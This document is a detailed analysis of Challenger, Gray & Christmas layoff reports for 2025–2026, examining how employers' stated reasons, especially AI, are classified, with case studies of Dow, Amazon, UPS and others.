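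Cuts attributed to DOGE downstream impact (826) can be hard to tell apart from those caused by other losses of government money. Becker's ASC Review reported that ECU Health in North Carolina was eliminating 31 positions because government funding for a health programme had ended. The DOGE label would apply only if the Department of Government Efficiency had caused that loss. Acquisition and merger (499) covers jobs that become redundant when companies combine, for example because the new company needs only one payroll office. This category is similar to restructuring, but the cuts result from an identifiable event.

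Employers cited tariffs, which are taxes on imports, as the reason for 294 cuts. Tariffs may have caused more, because they can affect employers that never pay them. For example, a retailer that pays more for imported shoes because of a tariff might save money by advertising less, and a website that sells advertising might then lose income and lay off staff. The website's managers would probably blame a weak advertising market, and Challenger could reasonably list the cuts under economic conditions or demand downturn.

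Andy Challenger described a similar chain of causes in March, when the firm published its February figures. He said tariffs and economic uncertainty had slowed digital advertising, and that this was among the pressures on technology companies. Those companies had announced 11,039 cuts in February, but the firm listed no cuts in any industry under tariffs that month. He evidently thought tariffs could contribute to job cuts without being the stated reason.

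Even if tariffs were the underlying cause of only a tenth of the cuts attributed to economic conditions, that would be about 2,800 cuts, nearly ten times the number attributed to tariffs. The tenth is only an illustration, because the published figures do not allow an estimate.

Tariffs may have caused more job cuts than employers attributed to them, but the industry totals do not show a clear effect either. Clothing companies, which depend heavily on imports, announced 2,055 cuts in January, up from 633 a year earlier. But car companies and retailers also buy many goods and parts from abroad, and their cuts fell, from 4,549 to 2,635 at car companies and from 6,419 to 3,193 at retailers.

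## Cuts explicitly attributed to AI

Challenger attributed 7,624 of January's job cuts to artificial intelligence. That was 7.0% of the month's total and put AI fifth among the reasons. More than half of these cuts probably come from one announcement by Dow, the chemicals maker.

Challenger counts a cut in this category only if the employer names AI when explaining it and Challenger judges that AI was the main reason. The employer doesn't have to show that software has taken over any work. Amazon's 16,000 cuts can't be in the category because they exceed its total. Amazon's January message to employees did not explicitly mention its use of AI, according to CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees*.

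Employers can mean very different things when they name AI. Suppose an insurer has 100 people answering customers' questions, cuts 50 of them and mentions AI in its statement. Any of these could be true:

- AI now does the work. A chatbot already answers half the questions, and 50 people have too little to do.
- The insurer expects AI to do the work. It plans to introduce the chatbot next year and is cutting the jobs in advance.
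- The insurer is moving money from staff to AI. It needs the 50 salaries to pay for engineers who will build an AI product, and the remaining 50 people will have to answer all the questions themselves.
- AI is not the reason. The insurer has lost a large customer, and it adds that it is also investing in AI.

Challenger could reasonably count the cuts under AI in every case except the one where the insurer lost a customer. But AI has replaced people only if the chatbot is already answering questions. If the insurer is cutting jobs because it expects the chatbot to do the work later, the chatbot may work less well than hoped and the insurer may have to hire people back. If the insurer is cutting the 50 jobs to free up money for AI, just as it might to pay for an expensive new office, it may hire nearly as many engineers as it lays off.

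Employers can also cut jobs because they lose customers to AI. Chegg, an online study-help company, cut 45% of its workforce in October 2025 and blamed the "new realities of AI" and lower traffic from Google. CBS News lists these cuts as AI-related, but Chegg was describing a threat to its business, and its own use of AI may have had little to do with them.

A stricter test would require employers to identify which tasks had changed. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast say a plan must name the work AI changes. This seems to be advice to employers, and there is no sign that Challenger uses it to classify cuts.

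### The category since 2023

Challenger attributed 79,449 job cuts to AI from 2023 through January 2026, or 3% of all the cuts it counted in that period. Of these, 54,836 came in 2025 and 7,624 in January 2026, which leaves 16,989 for 2023 and 2024 together. CBS News reported that the 2025 figure was more than 12 times that of 2023, so 2023 must have had fewer than 4,600 AI-attributed cuts and 2024 more than 12,000.

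The 3% average is a poor baseline for January's 7.0%. It includes early years when employers hardly cited AI, which lowers the average and partly explains why January looks high by comparison.

Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, bringing the total since 2023 to 214,218, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. About two-thirds of all cuts ever counted in this category came in 2026, and January accounted for only about 5% of the 11-month figure.

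About 51,000 of the 55,000 job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 were in technology, according to CBS News. In December 2026, Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too, and that they were connecting it to long-term plans for how work gets done (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Such plans usually involve work that employers expect AI to do later. A growing total could therefore mean that AI is replacing more people, that more employers expect it to, or that more employers are willing to mention it.

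Challenger recorded another 20,219 cuts in 2025 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a separate category for less clear cases. Adding them to the AI category would raise its 2025 figure by more than a third, to 75,055.

Employers attributed no cuts to the technology category in January 2026, so the 7,624 cuts attributed to AI are the total for both categories. Automation may still have played a part in other cuts, such as those at UPS.

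### Dow's announcement

On 29 January, Dow announced that it would cut about 4,500 jobs, or 13% of its workforce, as part of a programme called Transform to Outperform. Dow (2026) said the programme would raise annual operating EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) by at least $2 billion, "in part by utilizing AI and automation".

In the release, Dow did not say how many of the job cuts were due to AI. It expected about two-thirds of the benefit to come from higher productivity and one-third from growth, but did not say how much of either depended on AI. Its other aims were to simplify its operations, lower costs and modernise how it served customers.

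Executives gave analysts a more detailed account that day, which makes AI look less central. In the transcript, S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Dow Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), chief operating officer Karen Carter mentioned the 4,500 jobs when discussing a simpler operating model, which would also mean using fewer outside contractors. She then brought up AI and automation as part of "new ways of working". Later in the call, she said Dow was also looking at its layers of management to reduce bureaucracy, much the same reason Amazon had given for its cuts a day earlier.

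Frank Mitsch, an analyst at Fermium Research, asked how AI fitted into Dow's programme and whether it had produced a return yet. Chief executive Jim Fitterling replied that "it's not all AI". He said Dow would examine its work processes from end to end, remove steps and automate manual tasks, and that AI would offer many possibilities for this.

Fitterling said AI had already made it cheaper for Dow to research patents and review documents for lawsuits. During plant maintenance, drones and crawling robots with cameras could inspect equipment that workers would otherwise need scaffolding to reach. He did not say how many of the 4,500 jobs involved these tasks, and some of the savings on scaffolding may come from lower payments to contractors rather than from having fewer employees.

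The timetable also suggests that most of the change was still to come. Dow expected $500 million of the benefit in 2026, another $1.2 billion in 2027 and the last $300 million in 2028. Of the four cases, Dow's best fits an employer that expects AI to do the work, although AI was already doing a little of it and simplifying the organisation would explain some of the cuts without AI.

Dow also had financial reasons to cut jobs. It lost $2.4 billion in 2025, and its sales fell by about 7% to $40 billion, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive (2026). Reuters' *Dow to cut 4,500 jobs, forecasts weak revenue amid sluggish demand* (2026) reported the cuts alongside a disappointing revenue forecast. The company had already announced 1,500 job cuts in January 2025 and another 800 that summer, according to ClickOrlando's *Layoffs are piling up heightening worker anxiety* (2026). The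 1,500 cuts were part of an earlier plan to save $1 billion.

Given those losses and the earlier cuts, Dow would probably have eliminated more jobs in 2026 even without AI, but AI may have affected the number. The 4,500 cuts are nearly twice as many as the two 2025 rounds combined, and a company that expects to automate its paperwork can plan for a smaller staff than one that is only trimming its budget. Dow published nothing that shows how many of the 4,500 cuts came from each cause.

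Unlike UPS, Dow expected to pay severance to many workers. It set aside $600 million to $800 million, or roughly $130,000 to $180,000 for each job cut.

### Where Challenger counted the Dow cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not say which reason it assigned to Dow's job cuts, but it wrote that Dow had "cited a shift to implementing artificial intelligence and automation". Challenger did not mention weak demand or cost savings.

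The totals also suggest that Challenger counted the 4,500 cuts under AI. If it put them all under one reason, that reason can't have been cost-cutting, which had only 3,832 cuts. Restructuring had 20,044, but if that includes Amazon's 16,000, the remaining 4,044 are also too few. UPS accounts for almost all the cuts under contract loss. That leaves AI, economic conditions and closings, and only AI matches the firm's own description.

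If all 4,500 of Dow's cuts are in the AI category, they make up 59% of it, and all other employers account for the remaining 3,124. Dow's share of the category would then be almost as large as Amazon's share of restructuring seems to be. A chemicals maker would also have announced most of January's AI-attributed cuts, whereas nearly all of those in 2025 were in technology.

### Other employers that mentioned AI or automation

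Several other companies mentioned AI or automation when they announced cuts in January. Their announcements help show what such statements mean, but they can't be used to reconstruct Challenger's unpublished list.

Angi, an online marketplace for home repairs, came closest to saying that AI now does the work. On 7 January it announced about 350 job cuts in a notice to investors, Angi's *Form 8-K* (2026). It said the cuts were meant to reduce operating expenses and improve its organisational structure, "in light of AI-driven efficiency improvements". The wording suggests that at least some of the improvements had already happened. But Angi did not say what work AI had taken over, and it mentioned expenses first, so another reader could classify the cuts as cost-cutting or restructuring.

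The social media company Pinterest planned to cut less than 15% of its workforce and move the money to AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push* put the cut at fewer than 780 people. In a filing, Pinterest said it would shift resources towards "AI-focused roles and teams that drive AI adoption and execution". A spokesperson told CBS News that its strategy included "hiring AI-proficient talent".

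Pinterest therefore planned to replace some of its employees with other people. Its workforce might shrink by less than the announced number, because Challenger does not subtract new hires from its count of cuts. The teams that "drive AI adoption" might later use AI to do more of the company's work, but Pinterest did not give that as the reason for the January cuts.

Autodesk, which makes design software, mentioned AI but gave a different main reason. On 22 January it announced about 1,000 job cuts, or 7% of its workforce, mostly in sales. In *Organizational update to our employees* (2026), its chief executive listed the reasons in order of priority: completing a reorganisation of the sales teams, expanding the company's AI and cloud products, and making changes to corporate departments. He added that the cuts were not "an effort to replace people with AI".

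Reuters' *Autodesk cuts 7% of workforce to redirect investments to AI, cloud* (2026) put the second of the company's reasons in its headline. The report was accurate, since Autodesk did say it was reinvesting in AI. But someone who read only the headline would think the company was mainly moving money from staff to AI, although a reader of the chief executive's message would probably count the cuts under restructuring. If Challenger relied on news coverage for a case like this, it could record a different reason from the one the employer put first.

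Nike planned to cut 775 jobs, mainly at distribution centres in Tennessee and Mississippi. It said it was consolidating its operations and "accelerating the use of advanced technology and automation", according to FOX LA's *Nike plans to cut hundreds of jobs amid automation push* (2026). Nike did not name AI. Warehouse automation may include AI, for example to sort packages or predict orders, but it can equally mean conveyor belts and simpler machines.

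Nike's statement seems to fit well in the category "Technological Update (possibly AI)", but Challenger listed no January cuts there. If Challenger counted the Nike cuts in January, it must have treated another reason, perhaps the consolidation, as the main one, or classified "automation" as AI. Employers may therefore have cited new technology that month even though the category is empty.

| Employer | Announced cuts | Closest case |
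|---|---:|---|
| Dow | about 4,500 | Expects AI to do some of the work |
| Angi | about 350 | AI now does some of the work |
| Pinterest | fewer than 780 | Moves money from staff to AI |
| Autodesk | about 1,000 | Mentions AI but gives another main reason |
| Nike | 775 | Cites automation without naming AI |

Of these employers, only Angi suggested that AI had already made a specific group of cuts possible, and its 350 jobs were 0.3% of January's total. AI could have replaced more people than that, since Dow was already using it for some tasks and smaller employers may have made similar announcements that got less attention. But most of the cuts that can be traced to an employer citing AI involved future plans or a change in company spending.

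Dow, Pinterest and Angi together announced at most about 5,630 cuts. If Challenger attributed all of them to AI, other employers must account for about 2,000 of its published total of 7,624. Adding the cuts at Autodesk and Nike would bring the sum to about 7,400, but that is weak evidence that Challenger counted them. Autodesk denied that it was replacing people with AI, Nike never mentioned AI, and other employers could easily account for the remaining 2,000.

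Reuters and Challenger described some of the same announcements differently. *FACTBOX-Corporate America continues job cuts in 2026 in efficiency push* (Reuters, 2026) lists 13 companies with a short note on each, and mentions AI in the notes for Pinterest, Autodesk and Angi. Its note on Dow describes a restructuring to raise profits and doesn't mention AI, while Challenger described the same announcement as a shift to AI. Dow's statements support both descriptions, but in a count that allows one reason per cut, the choice between them determines whether 4,500 jobs are attributed to AI.

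### How two decisions change AI's share

The AI share depends heavily on how Challenger classified the cuts at Dow and Amazon. The table is based on the assumption that Challenger counted Dow under AI and Amazon under restructuring, and it shows how the share would change if each company's cuts moved to the other category. The monthly total stays at 108,435.

| Classification | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all cuts | Rank of AI |
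|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 7,624 | 7.0% | 5th |
| Dow under restructuring | 3,124 | 2.9% | 6th |
| Amazon under AI | 23,624 | 21.8% | 3rd |
| Both changes | 19,124 | 17.6% | 3rd |

If Dow's cuts were attributed to another reason, AI would have been a minor reason for January's cuts, behind cost-cutting. If Amazon's cuts were added to the AI count, AI would have accounted for more than a fifth of all cuts, close to the number attributed to economic conditions. Excluding the UPS plan from the total would widen the range of AI's possible share to between 4.0% and 30.1%.

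Because Challenger records the reason an employer states, the case for lowering AI's share by counting Dow under restructuring is stronger than the case for raising it to 21.8% by counting Amazon under AI. Dow's executives linked the 4,500 job cuts to a simpler organisation and described AI as one part of a larger programme. Counting Amazon under AI would replace the reason the company gave in January with its chief executive's prediction about AI from the year before.

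The 2.9% and 21.8% figures each attribute either all or none of the cuts in an announcement to AI, when AI may have caused only some of them. Neither figure is therefore an estimate of how many jobs AI eliminated, and the true share need not lie between them. Suppose AI caused one in ten of the cuts at Dow and Amazon. That would be 450 jobs at Dow and 1,600 at Amazon, or 2,050 in all. The published figures include 4,500 from Dow and none from Amazon, so they would be too high overall. If AI caused half of the cuts at both companies, the total would be 10,250, and the published figures would be far too low.

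Adding Amazon's cuts to the AI total still leaves 84,811 of January's cuts under other reasons, and AI could have contributed to some of them. When Andy Challenger published the January figures, he said it was difficult to say how much AI was affecting layoffs.

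## How the January shares compare with 2025

Employers attributed 7.0% of January's job cuts to AI, up from 4.5% for 2025 as a whole. Other shares changed much more, and contract loss went from a minor reason to the leading one. The table's 2025 figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), which covers December and the full year. The table gives the 2025 shares twice because the DOGE Actions category accounted for almost a quarter of that year's cuts and none of January's.

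| Cited reason | Cuts in 2025 | Share of 2025 | Share of 2025 without DOGE Actions | Share of January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DOGE Actions | 293,753 | 24.4% | – | none |
| Market/economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% | 27.7% | 26.2% |
| Closing | 191,480 | 15.9% | 21.0% | 11.7% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
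| Bankruptcy | 38,883 | 3.2% | 4.3% | none |
| Acquisition/merger | 25,622 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| No reason provided | 21,918 | 1.8% | 2.4% | none |
| DOGE downstream impact | 20,976 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% | 2.2% | none |
| Contract loss | 16,797 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 28.4% |
| Demand downturn | 9,802 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Tariffs | 7,908 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
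| All other reasons | 35,971 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| **Total** | **1,206,374** | **100%** | **100%** | **100%** |

The increase in contract loss was due to UPS, without whose plan the category would have accounted for 1.0% of January's cuts, slightly less than in 2025. In a more ordinary year, many of the cuts attributed to contract loss probably come from suppliers such as cleaning and staffing firms. Andy Challenger said that in uncertain times companies "cut vendors and outside services before looking at their own workforces", and that it therefore made sense that service companies had lost contracts and workers in 2025.

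Restructuring's share was probably higher in January because of Amazon. If Challenger attributed all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts to restructuring, that reason accounts for only 4.4% of the cuts other employers announced in January, far below its 2025 share.

The share of cuts attributed to closings fell, possibly in part because retailers announced only 2.9% of all cuts in January, compared with 7.7% in 2025. The share attributed to bankruptcy fell to zero, but almost any month would be well below the 2025 average, which was raised by a single month. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), employers attributed 35,172 cuts to bankruptcy in February 2025, or 90% of the year's bankruptcy cuts.

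### DOGE Actions

DOGE Actions, the leading reason for job cuts in 2025, covers the Department of Government Efficiency's direct cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors. Most of these cuts came early in the year. Government employers of all kinds announced 279,445 cuts in the first quarter and 28,722 in the other nine months. Blumenfeld wrote that by early December the department had caused no new announcements for two months. The category was still empty in January.

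The cuts attributed to DOGE Actions came from a single employer, the federal government, and lowered every other reason's share of the 2025 total. Including them makes sense in a record of everything employers announced that year, but is less useful for judging whether employers cited AI or the economy more often in January than before.

Excluding DOGE Actions, the share of job cuts attributed to economic conditions fell slightly, from 27.7% in 2025 to 26.2% in January. With DOGE Actions included, the share appears to have risen, from 21.0%. If the suspected error over Trinity Health is real, the January share was only about 15%, and the fall was much larger.

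Even without DOGE Actions, the 2025 total includes other cuts tied to federal policy, with 20,976 at organisations that lost federal money because of DOGE and another 9,058 that Challenger listed under "Federal Cuts/Shutdown".

### AI's share of the 2025 cuts

The published share for AI in 2025 is 4.5%. It becomes more comparable with January if we exclude DOGE Actions, which reduces the total from 1,206,374 cuts to 912,621, and add the 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" to the AI count.

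| Calculation | AI cuts | All cuts | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| Without DOGE Actions | 54,836 | 912,621 | 6.0% |
| With technological updates | 75,055 | 1,206,374 | 6.2% |
| With both changes | 75,055 | 912,621 | 8.2% |

Neither adjustment would change January's 7.0%, because neither category had any job cuts that month. January's share is higher than the 2025 share with either adjustment alone, but lower than the 2025 share of 8.2% with both.

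Whether AI's share rose therefore depends on how many of the technological updates involved AI. With DOGE Actions left out, AI's share would be the same in both periods if AI was behind about 46% of those 20,219 cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) described the category as covering automation and possibly AI. In 2026 the firm listed automation separately, with 1,353 cuts by the end of May. Some of the 20,219 cuts probably had nothing to do with AI, so 8.2% is best read as an upper limit on AI's share in 2025.

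The two categories are still worth considering together. Employers announced all 20,219 cuts attributed to technological updates before August 2025, and attributed only 10,375 to AI in that period. From September to December, they attributed 44,461 cuts to AI and none to technological updates. Employers may have become more willing to name AI, or Challenger may have become more willing to use the AI label. Either change would have raised AI's share even if employers were cutting jobs for the same reasons as before.

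In a 2026 Econbrowser post, the economist Menzie Chinn noted that AI accounted for only 7% of January's cuts and 4.5% of those in 2025. He deliberately favoured the case for AI by adding technological updates, which raised the 2025 share to 6.2%, compared with 24.4% for DOGE Actions. Chinn still thought it likely that AI was only beginning to affect the labour market, and advised readers to watch for breaks in historical trends.

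Chinn's figures support his point that AI was a small reason for announced cuts in 2025. But his 6.2% includes DOGE Actions in the total, and one could reasonably exclude them and get a higher share.

Leaving out DOGE Actions but keeping UPS in January is also somewhat inconsistent, since both are very large cuts by one employer. Without UPS, AI's January share is 9.7%. Leaving out UPS's October 2025 cuts as well raises the highest 2025 figure from 8.2% to about 8.7%. On this comparison, AI's share was a little higher in January, even with every technological update counted as AI.

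### One month against a yearly average

AI's 2025 average covers eight months in which employers rarely cited it and four in which the figures varied widely. The September figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025).

| Period in 2025 | AI-attributed cuts | All cuts | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January–August | 10,375 | 892,362 | 1.2% |
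| September | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
| October | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
| December | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |

AI's share of announced job cuts varied widely from month to month in 2025, and October alone accounts for 57% of the year's AI-attributed cuts. Someone who compared October's share with the 1.8% average for the previous nine months might have concluded that AI had suddenly become a major cause of job loss and, using the same method two months later, that it had almost stopped being one. January's 7.0% is well within the range of monthly shares in 2025.

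Whether AI's share rose or fell depends on the baseline. The January share was higher than the share for 2025 as a whole, but half the 14.4% of the last three months of 2025. The full-year share is low partly because 41% of the year's cuts came in the first quarter, when DOGE Actions raised the total and employers seldom mentioned AI.

Employers attributed 7,624 job cuts to AI in January, slightly more than in September or November, but AI's share of all cuts was smaller than in either month because the UPS plan made the January total so large. By number, January looks much like the months of late 2025 in which no very large employer cited AI.

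The number of layoff plans varied much less than the number of jobs cut. Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracked nearly 450 plans in October 2025, up roughly an eighth from just under 400 in September, while the number of job cuts nearly tripled. In March 2025, employers announced 275,240 cuts in only about 350 plans.

A comparison with January 2025, when employers announced 49,795 cuts, would account for the usual rise in cuts at the start of the year. Challenger's tables of reasons, unlike its industry tables, do not include the same month a year earlier. Even with that comparison, one large employer's cuts in either month could determine the result. A high share for several months in a row, from many different employers, would be better evidence of a trend.

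### UPS and Amazon in October 2025

UPS and Amazon also announced large cuts in October 2025, and Challenger seems to have recorded different reasons for them then. This is an inference from the firm's totals by industry, state and reason. The totals below all rose sharply in October.

| Total | Average month, January–September 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehousing | 4,727 | 47,878 | 2,094 |
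| Georgia | 3,482 | 46,710 | 1,296 |
| Cost-cutting | 2,983 | 50,437 | 3,132 |
| Technology | 11,986 | 33,281 | 12,377 |
| Washington state | 4,172 | 40,108 | 911 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1,931 | 31,039 | 6,280 |

October's job-cut totals were similar for the warehousing industry, the state of Georgia and the reason "cost-cutting", and also for technology, Washington and AI. UPS has its headquarters in Georgia and Amazon in Washington. CME Group pointed out that warehousing and technology together accounted for over half of October's cuts, as did cost-cutting and AI. The two industries had 81,159 cuts, and employers gave the two reasons for 81,476.

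The case is strongest for UPS, where Marketplace reported 48,000 cuts. No reason except cost-cutting accounted for more than 31,039 cuts in October, so the firm must have put UPS under cost-cutting unless it used a much lower number or divided the cuts between reasons. It also cannot have counted UPS as a transportation company that month, because the whole transportation industry had only 215 cuts.

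Challenger did not count exactly 48,000 cuts under a single industry and state, since that is more than the totals for both warehousing and Georgia. An AI jobs report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025) cites an Associated Press story that gave 48,000 as the number of jobs UPS had cut so far that year. UPS had announced a first round of cuts in the spring, so some of the jobs in the October figure may already have been in Challenger's count.

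In January, Challenger counted UPS as a transportation company and apparently gave contract loss as the reason for its cuts. UPS was reducing its Amazon parcels in both October and January, so part of the difference between January and 2025 seems to come from a change in how Challenger labeled the UPS cuts. If Challenger had put about 46,000 UPS cuts under contract loss in October, contract loss would have accounted for about 5% of the 2025 total instead of 1.4%, and cost-cutting for about 3% instead of 6.7%.

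The change of industry also affects later comparisons. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) says that transportation cuts in the first eight months of 2026 were up 271% from the same months of 2025, and attributes the increase to high costs and changes in trade. But the January UPS plan accounts for 30,000 of the industry's 42,279 cuts, and without it the increase is 8%.

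#### Whether Amazon was counted under AI

Amazon is harder to place because it is unclear how many of its cuts Challenger recorded. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the October data included layoffs at UPS, Amazon and Target. Amazon had confirmed 14,000 cuts, but Challenger's chief executive, John Challenger, spoke of "potentially 30,000" there when he commented on the October figures. His firm therefore knew of the larger number but may not have used it.

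October's AI total fits a figure of 30,000 for Amazon better than one of 14,000. If Amazon accounted for 30,000 of the cuts attributed to AI that month, other employers accounted for 1,039, including 39 at a Californian telehealth company that Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned later. If Amazon accounted for 14,000, other employers accounted for 17,039, almost as many as all employers had attributed to AI in the previous nine months.

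The Washington total also fits 30,000 better. It would leave 10,108 cuts for the rest of the state, not far above the 8,936 that Challenger recorded there in September. A figure of 14,000 would leave 26,108 cuts, which is possible in a state with other very large employers but would need another explanation. Subtracting 30,000 from the technology total leaves an unusually quiet month for the industry, while subtracting 14,000 leaves a busy one. Both are plausible, so that total does not help to decide between the figures.

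If Challenger recorded 30,000 cuts at Amazon under one reason, only AI fits. Cost-cutting is the only other reason with a large enough total, and UPS's cuts account for most of that total. If the number was 14,000, Challenger could also have put Amazon under economic conditions or closings, but then nearly all of the 31,039 cuts attributed to AI would have to come from other employers.

Challenger probably counted 30,000 Amazon cuts under AI in October, though it has not confirmed this. That label would not match the explanation from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had said the October cuts were not really driven by AI. It would also differ from the restructuring label that Challenger seems to have used in January for the cuts that completed the same reorganisation.

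#### What the October figure would mean for January

If this inference is right, Amazon accounts for 55% of all AI-attributed cuts in 2025. Challenger may also have counted some of Amazon's jobs twice. Amazon confirmed 14,000 cuts in October and announced another 16,000 in January, for a total of 30,000. If Challenger had already recorded 30,000 in October, it counted the January cuts a second time. It does not seem to have corrected for this, since its August 2026 report still gave October's total as 153,074 and its January count included the full 16,000.

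The rise in AI's share would be larger if Amazon's cuts had the same label in both months. The table excludes DOGE Actions from the 2025 total and assumes that Challenger recorded 30,000 Amazon cuts in October.

| Treatment of Amazon | AI's share in 2025 | AI's share in January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI in October, restructuring in January | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Restructuring in both months | 2.7% | 7.0% |
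| AI in both months | 6.0% | 21.8% |

If Amazon's cuts are counted under restructuring in both months, AI's share more than doubles from 2.7% in 2025. Adding all the 2025 cuts attributed to technological updates raises the 2025 figure to only 4.9%, still below the January share. But almost all of the increase from 2.7% would come from Dow. Without Dow's 4,500 cuts, AI's January share would be 3.0%.

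If Amazon's cuts are counted under AI in both October and January, AI's share of cuts more than triples, but most of January's AI-attributed cuts would be jobs that Challenger had already counted in October. Neither way of counting gives much evidence that more employers cited AI in January.

### AI's share through 2026

AI's share rose sharply in March and stayed high until July. It was low from August to October and rose again in November.

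| Month in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All cuts | AI's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
| February | 4,680 | 48,307 | 9.7% |
| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September | about 3,900 | 43,281 | about 9% |
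| October | about 1,300 | 43,994 | about 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |
| **January–November** | **142,393** | **692,510** | **20.6%** |

The March figure comes from Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High* (2025), a page that the site keeps updating, and the April figure comes from CME Group (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) gives the June figure. The February figure is the 87,714 AI-attributed cuts through May minus the cuts in the other four months.

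The figures for September and October are estimates. Employers attributed 116,175 cuts to AI through August and 142,393 through November. Subtracting November's 20,992 from the difference leaves 5,226 for September and October, or 6.0% of the cuts in those two months. 中财网 reported that November's number was more than 16 times October's, so October had fewer than 1,312 and September had the rest. These estimates agree with the share of about 21% for the first nine months that 李 (2026) reported in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*.

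Employers cited AI for less than 10% of the cuts in five months and more than a quarter in the other six. This split would be expected if the share depended on whether a few large employers cited AI, but confirming that would require the list of announcements.

Technology companies accounted for most of the spring increase. They announced 115,693 cuts from March to July, while employers in all industries attributed 100,409 cuts to AI. 中财网 listed Block, Snap and Atlassian among the companies that had announced large AI-related cuts during the year. In May, the month with the most AI-attributed cuts since Challenger began tracking them, financial technology companies announced another 5,731 cuts and attributed most of them to AI.

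AI's share fell to 6.5% in August, when technology companies announced fewer cuts. It did not recover in September, even though the industry's cuts rose by 77%, to 10,799. Employers attributed only about 3,900 cuts to AI that month.

In November the increase came from industries other than technology. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts, so at least 14,043 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts, or two-thirds, came from other industries. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts and insurers 5,711. 中财网 linked AI to efficiency plans at the insurer Allstate and reported that Procter & Gamble would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce.

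Procter & Gamble may account for a large part of November's AI total. The company is based in Ohio, which led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier, Blumenfeld reported. If Challenger put the company's plan under AI, the November figure includes jobs that may not disappear until 2030. Challenger also counted a Procter & Gamble announcement in August, when consumer products companies announced 10,057 cuts. It cannot have put most of those under AI, because it listed only 3,462 cuts under AI across all industries.

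AI's share for the year so far is 20.6%, more than four times its share in 2025. Part of the increase comes from the smaller total, since employers announced 41% fewer cuts than in the first 11 months of 2025, mainly because the federal cuts had ended. If employers had attributed the same number of cuts to AI as in those months (54,694), its share would still have risen to 7.9%. The rest of the increase occurred because employers attributed more cuts to AI.

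AI's 7.0% share in January looks low for 2026 compared with later months, but it did not clearly begin the rise to the spring figures, since the number of AI-attributed cuts fell in February before tripling in March. From August to October, AI's share averaged 6.2%, slightly less than in January and close to the 6.0% for 2025 without DOGE Actions.

The later months also show which of January's other differences from 2025 lasted. The table compares January with the seven months that followed.

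| Cited reason | 2025 without DOGE Actions | January 2026 | February–August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial intelligence | 6.0% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Closing | 21.0% | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| Market/economic conditions | 27.7% | 26.2% | 18.3% |
| Restructuring | 14.6% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| Cost-cutting | 8.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Contract loss | 1.8% | 28.4% | 2.7% |

The shares of cuts attributed to contract loss, closings, restructuring and cost-cutting all later moved back towards their 2025 levels, so their January departures from those levels were mostly temporary. The lasting changes were in the shares for AI and economic conditions, which in January were still within two percentage points of their 2025 levels.

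## Whether stated reasons show why jobs were cut

The Challenger report records what employers said about their job cuts, but many readers want to know what caused them. Suppose a software company lays off 200 customer-support staff and says AI has made their jobs unnecessary. A reader could draw any of these conclusions:

- The company named AI as its reason.
- Its managers believed that AI was the reason.
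- The company would have kept the 200 jobs if it had not had AI.

Anyone can check what reason a company gave for cutting jobs. Budgets and emails might show what its managers believed, but outsiders rarely see them. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI, so researchers can only estimate it, for example by comparing the company with similar ones that did not adopt AI.

Managers who name AI as the reason for job cuts may privately blame something else, such as poor sales. This is called AI washing. But managers may also believe what they say and be wrong. The payments company Klarna froze hiring because of AI, then began recruiting again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a person, as Clifford reported in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (2025). If Klarna's managers meant what they said about AI, they made a bad forecast rather than engaging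 in AI washing.

AI can also lead to job cuts when an employer spends money on AI instead of salaries, as Pinterest planned to. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to a Financial Times analysis republished by The Irish Times (2026). Atlassian might have kept those employees if it had not wanted the money for AI.

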